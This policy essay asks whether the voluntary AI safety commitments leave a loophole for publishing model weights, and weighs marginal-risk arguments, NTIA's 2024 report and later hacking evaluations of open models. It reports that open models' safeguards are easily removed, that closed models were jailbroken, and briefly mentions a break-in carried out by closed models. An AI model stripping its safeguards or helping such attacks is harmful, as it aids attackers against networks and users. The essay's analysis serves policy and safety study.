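| The company publishes them after testing | No | Only if publication poses "substantial risks" | Only if the risk exceeds the company's own threshold and "deploy" includes publishing |
| The company publishes them without testing | Yes, of commitment 1 on red-teaming | Yes, of Action 1 on testing | Yes, of paragraph I on risk assessment, at least if "deploy" includes publishing |

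Under all three texts, whether a theft or leak counts as a breach depends on the precautions the company took, so a well-defended company that loses its weights to spies has kept its word. Publishing without testing is the only fairly clear breach, and it violates the passages on testing rather than those on weights. If the model fell outside the White House scope clause, even that would not breach the White House commitments.

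The White House commitments allow a company to publish a model's weights after testing it, whatever the tests found. If testers reported that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company could still upload the weights. It could also leave the finding out of its public report, because commitment 6 lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

### The critics' argument

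Kahn's complaint about Meta in 2023 was an early version of the charge. In full, it has three premises:

1. The promise to guard weights exists to keep dangerous abilities from malicious people.
2. Publishing the weights gives those people what a theft would give them.
3. The texts set no condition that a company must meet before it publishes.

If all three are true, the promise guards against theft but allows open release, which is more harmful. A thief may keep the weights private, while a developer that publishes them makes them available to every criminal at once.

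### What the promise was for

A defender of the White House text can argue that it was always meant to protect American companies' trade secrets and the country's lead in AI, rather than to keep weights from malicious people in general. Commitment 3 treats weights as core intellectual property, and officials in 2023 were worried about Chinese spies. On this view, a company that releases its own weights does not break the promise, because nothing has been stolen.

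The promise to secure model weights must be about more than trade secrets, which companies already had good commercial reasons to protect. Governments ask for promises when companies might neglect a public interest. National security is a better explanation, but it supports the critics who call the exception a loophole, because a foreign intelligence service can download a published model as easily as anyone else.

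The defender could reply that publication, unlike theft, also has strategic benefits. In its 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, Meta argued that open American models become the standard that developers around the world build on. That may be a good reason to accept the risk of publishing a particular model, but it does not show that the risk is absent or that companies should be free to ignore it.

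The objection fails against the Seoul text. Paragraph III describes securing weights as a way to keep severe risks below a threshold, which is the purpose the critics say the promise has.

### Theft and publication compared

Unlike theft, publication gives the weights to defenders as well as attackers. Meta argued that if someone steals a closed model, only its developer has the information needed to limit the harm, because outsiders have never been able to examine it. An open model's faults are more likely to be known already. A developer that plans to publish a model can also prepare it for release.

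How much this helps depends on the danger. If attackers and defenders get the same tool for finding software flaws, defenders who act quickly can repair the flaws first. Defenders may not have that chance in biology. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

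The premise is therefore too simple for hacking but close to the truth for biological weapons. The critics' case is also stronger than the premise implies in one respect, because publishing weights makes them available to far more malicious people than most thefts would.

### Whether the texts leave release unconditional

The most obvious defence of the exception is that nobody can keep a published file secret. Critics can accept this and still ask for a condition that developers must meet before they publish the weights.

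Guarding the weights until release also leaves the developer free to decide whether to release them, even if it plans to give them away, and this is the best positive reason for the wording. However, the public benefits from this freedom only if the developer chooses well, and the companies made no promise to the White House about how they would decide.

The promises on testing partly fill this gap. Under all three texts, a company should test a major new model before releasing it, and a company that learns of a serious danger may well withhold the model to protect its reputation. But a test cannot stop a release unless the company has decided beforehand what result would be too dangerous. None of the texts expressly requires testing what the model can do after fine-tuning.

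The exception for released weights is sensible in itself, but the White House commitments as a whole leave a loophole because nothing else in them would prevent a company from publishing dangerous weights. The Hiroshima code has a vague condition on release in its preamble. The Seoul commitments have a real condition if "deploy" includes publishing weights, but their remaining weakness is that each company sets its own threshold.

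"Loophole" is also misleading if it implies that companies found a gap the drafters had missed. Ee and O'Brien's analysis suggests that the omission more likely resulted from the companies' disagreement about open release.

### The case for openness

The gap would hardly matter if publishing weights did little harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. For example, an open model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

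They proposed assessing each kind of misuse in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

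The researchers also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models to find flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model for this. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, anyone could get round the safeguards, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

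The method is sound, but its results go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws a low rating on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. They also warned that their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

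In its submission to NTIA, Meta based its argument on marginal risk and gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software. Criminals could write these emails before language models existed, and the best defences, such as stronger logins, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Meta also argued that closed models give "an illusion of security", because their weights can leak and equally good open models will appear.

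The risk that a closed model's weights will leak is a weak argument for publishing them, because publishing makes their release certain and the risk can be a reason to improve security instead. The existence of equally good open models is a stronger argument, at least for a developer that is not ahead of the others.

Meta also accepted more limits on release than its public defence of openness suggests. It wrote that not every model should be open and that highly advanced ones might go to researchers first. It had let only a small group of researchers use Audiobox, a model that could imitate people's voices, and it had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It urged the government to develop standard tests and thresholds to help determine "whether we decide to release certain models". A shared condition for release would have been compatible with that request.

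### NTIA's finding of July 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for a report on open models. NTIA received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. In the Associated Press article *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, O'Brien (2024) presented the report as support for openness. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the report showed "real benefits in the openness of these technologies".

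In the finding itself, NTIA concluded more cautiously that there was too little evidence to determine whether restrictions on open models were warranted or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed benchmarks and be ready to restrict access to models if the risks grew.

NTIA used a demanding definition of marginal risk. The agency counted a risk only if that risk was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technology, and greater for future open models than for those people could already download. NTIA acknowledged that little evidence could meet this standard, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released. They might therefore be able to prove that a model was too dangerous to release only after its developer had released it.

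NTIA also rejected a common misuse of risk comparisons, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Pointing to a competitor's model is therefore not enough to defend a release.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a large group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Ten of the fifteen companies that had joined the White House commitments in 2023 signed it, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported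 that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. A company can consistently see those risks and oppose a ban, but the timing made OpenAI's position harder to interpret.

The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they thought that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

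These are good arguments against a ban. They are less relevant to the loophole charge, because a company could test its models after fine-tuning and withhold only the dangerous ones, while still releasing others openly. The letter's signatories say little about this. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which has the same weakness for published weights as Zuckerberg's plan to adjust once harmful examples emerge.

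Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a reply, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and pointed out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. Anthropic wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking and biology and for failures to reliably follow their developers' intentions. The company disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle the question for each model.

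That position is close to the premise of the loophole argument, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells closed models, and, as Axios noted, developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Many of the letter's signatories have the opposite interest, because they build products on open models or rent out the computers that run them. Neither side's interest shows that its argument is wrong.

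Researchers had made a similar case before open models were this capable. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had brought large net benefits so far, but expected some future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They gave reasons to doubt that openness would make AI safer, as it often had with ordinary software. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary code once it is found, but flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix. Malicious users also have an incentive not to install a corrected version.

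In 2023, Seger and colleagues could offer little evidence of harm because they were writing mostly about models that did not yet exist. Their discussion of hacking was one of six analyses that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete.

### How close open models are to the frontier

Several organisations now measure the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares their hacking abilities. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers both hacking and general ability.

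| Measured by | Models | Ability | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Open models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026 estimate) | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap is months long in all of these figures, but they do not show it closing steadily, partly because the two organisations use different tests. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

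One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

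The simulated network had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But the testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, which customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

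GLM-5.3 can also shorten the time defenders have to act. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the fix can be public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

### What misuse has followed

There is less evidence of actual harm from released models than of what they are able to do. The clearest case is still the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024, although the models that made them are much weaker than the ones in the table.

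For hacking, the most direct report comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. According to OODA Loop, TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, mainly open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's. The researchers could not always identify the model, and the groups may have increased their attacks for other reasons too. Even if the weights had been closed, the groups could presumably have got help from Chinese developers. The report is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence of how much publishing the weights helped them.

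Other reports show that misuse would be easy. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums had discussed how simple it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on that site in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many of these may serve harmless purposes, such as writing fiction or testing a company's own security.

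SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article reports that testers found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Closed models are therefore not reliably safe, but their developers can respond when testers find a weakness.

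TechNode (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's closed models. Anyone who counts the harm done with GLM-5.2 should also count this benefit, and not assume that keeping weights closed would have prevented the attack.

### What NTIA's finding is worth now

In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding was reasonable at the time, but it is poor evidence about a model released in late 2026. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

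The agency also suggested that the government watch the abilities of the leading closed models and how long open models take to match them. Closed models have since become much more capable, and open ones follow within months. By NTIA's indicators, the government should now reassess the question. Its tests with AISI are a good example of the monitoring NTIA asked for.

This does not prove that the government should restrict open models. NTIA also wanted officials to weigh the benefits, which have grown along with the models. But a company cannot cite the 2024 finding as evidence that its newest model is safe to publish, because the agency wrote that its report gave little insight into future releases.

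### Ways to close the gap

A release criterion, in which a company names in advance the level of dangerous ability at which it will not publish a model's weights, would fix the omission most directly. That level should be absolute, to prevent the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

Keeping a model closed because of its hacking skills would also hurt defenders, since those skills made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face. It could also put the companies that accept the criterion at a disadvantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot joined neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and Meta warned in 2024 that other countries would take American companies' place if they stopped publishing models. Seger and colleagues' words "at least initially" suggest a way to reduce both problems. The company could review its decision at fixed intervals and publish the model once defences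 have improved.

Tests on altered versions would show what attackers could do with the weights after training away the safeguards. Seger and colleagues recommended such tests in 2023, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a company can carry them out. The tests require experts and a lot of computing power, which could be a heavy burden for a university or a startup. Anthropic supports exempting less capable models for this reason. The tests also create a danger, because the company builds the most harmful version of its model that it can. It then has to guard or destroy those weights, even if it publishes the original.

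Staged access, in which selected defenders and researchers use the model before its weights are released, gives defenders a head start and lets the developer change its mind. But a few weeks may be too short to learn much. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society can take months and sometimes years. Meanwhile, competitors may overtake the model, and outsiders the developer did not select have to wait.

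The developer also has to decide whether to share the weights or only offer access through its own service. If it shares the weights, a partner may leak them, as apparently happened with the first LLaMA. Offering only access avoids that risk but excludes researchers who need to examine the weights and hospitals that cannot send patients' data to another company.

Governments could make any of these measures compulsory. Seger and colleagues thought this would be necessary because developers might not adopt the measures voluntarily. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Rules in one country also have limited reach, and Anthropic accepts that testing would need to be global to be effective. The US government's review is voluntary even for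 American developers. It reportedly left out open models in early August, although PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported a week later that officials were preparing to include them.

Tests on altered versions of a model are the best place to start. They leave a developer free to publish, and they do not require companies to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which the companies could not do in 2023. The other measures also depend on these tests, because a company needs to know what people could do with the weights before it can apply a release criterion or decide when to end staged access.
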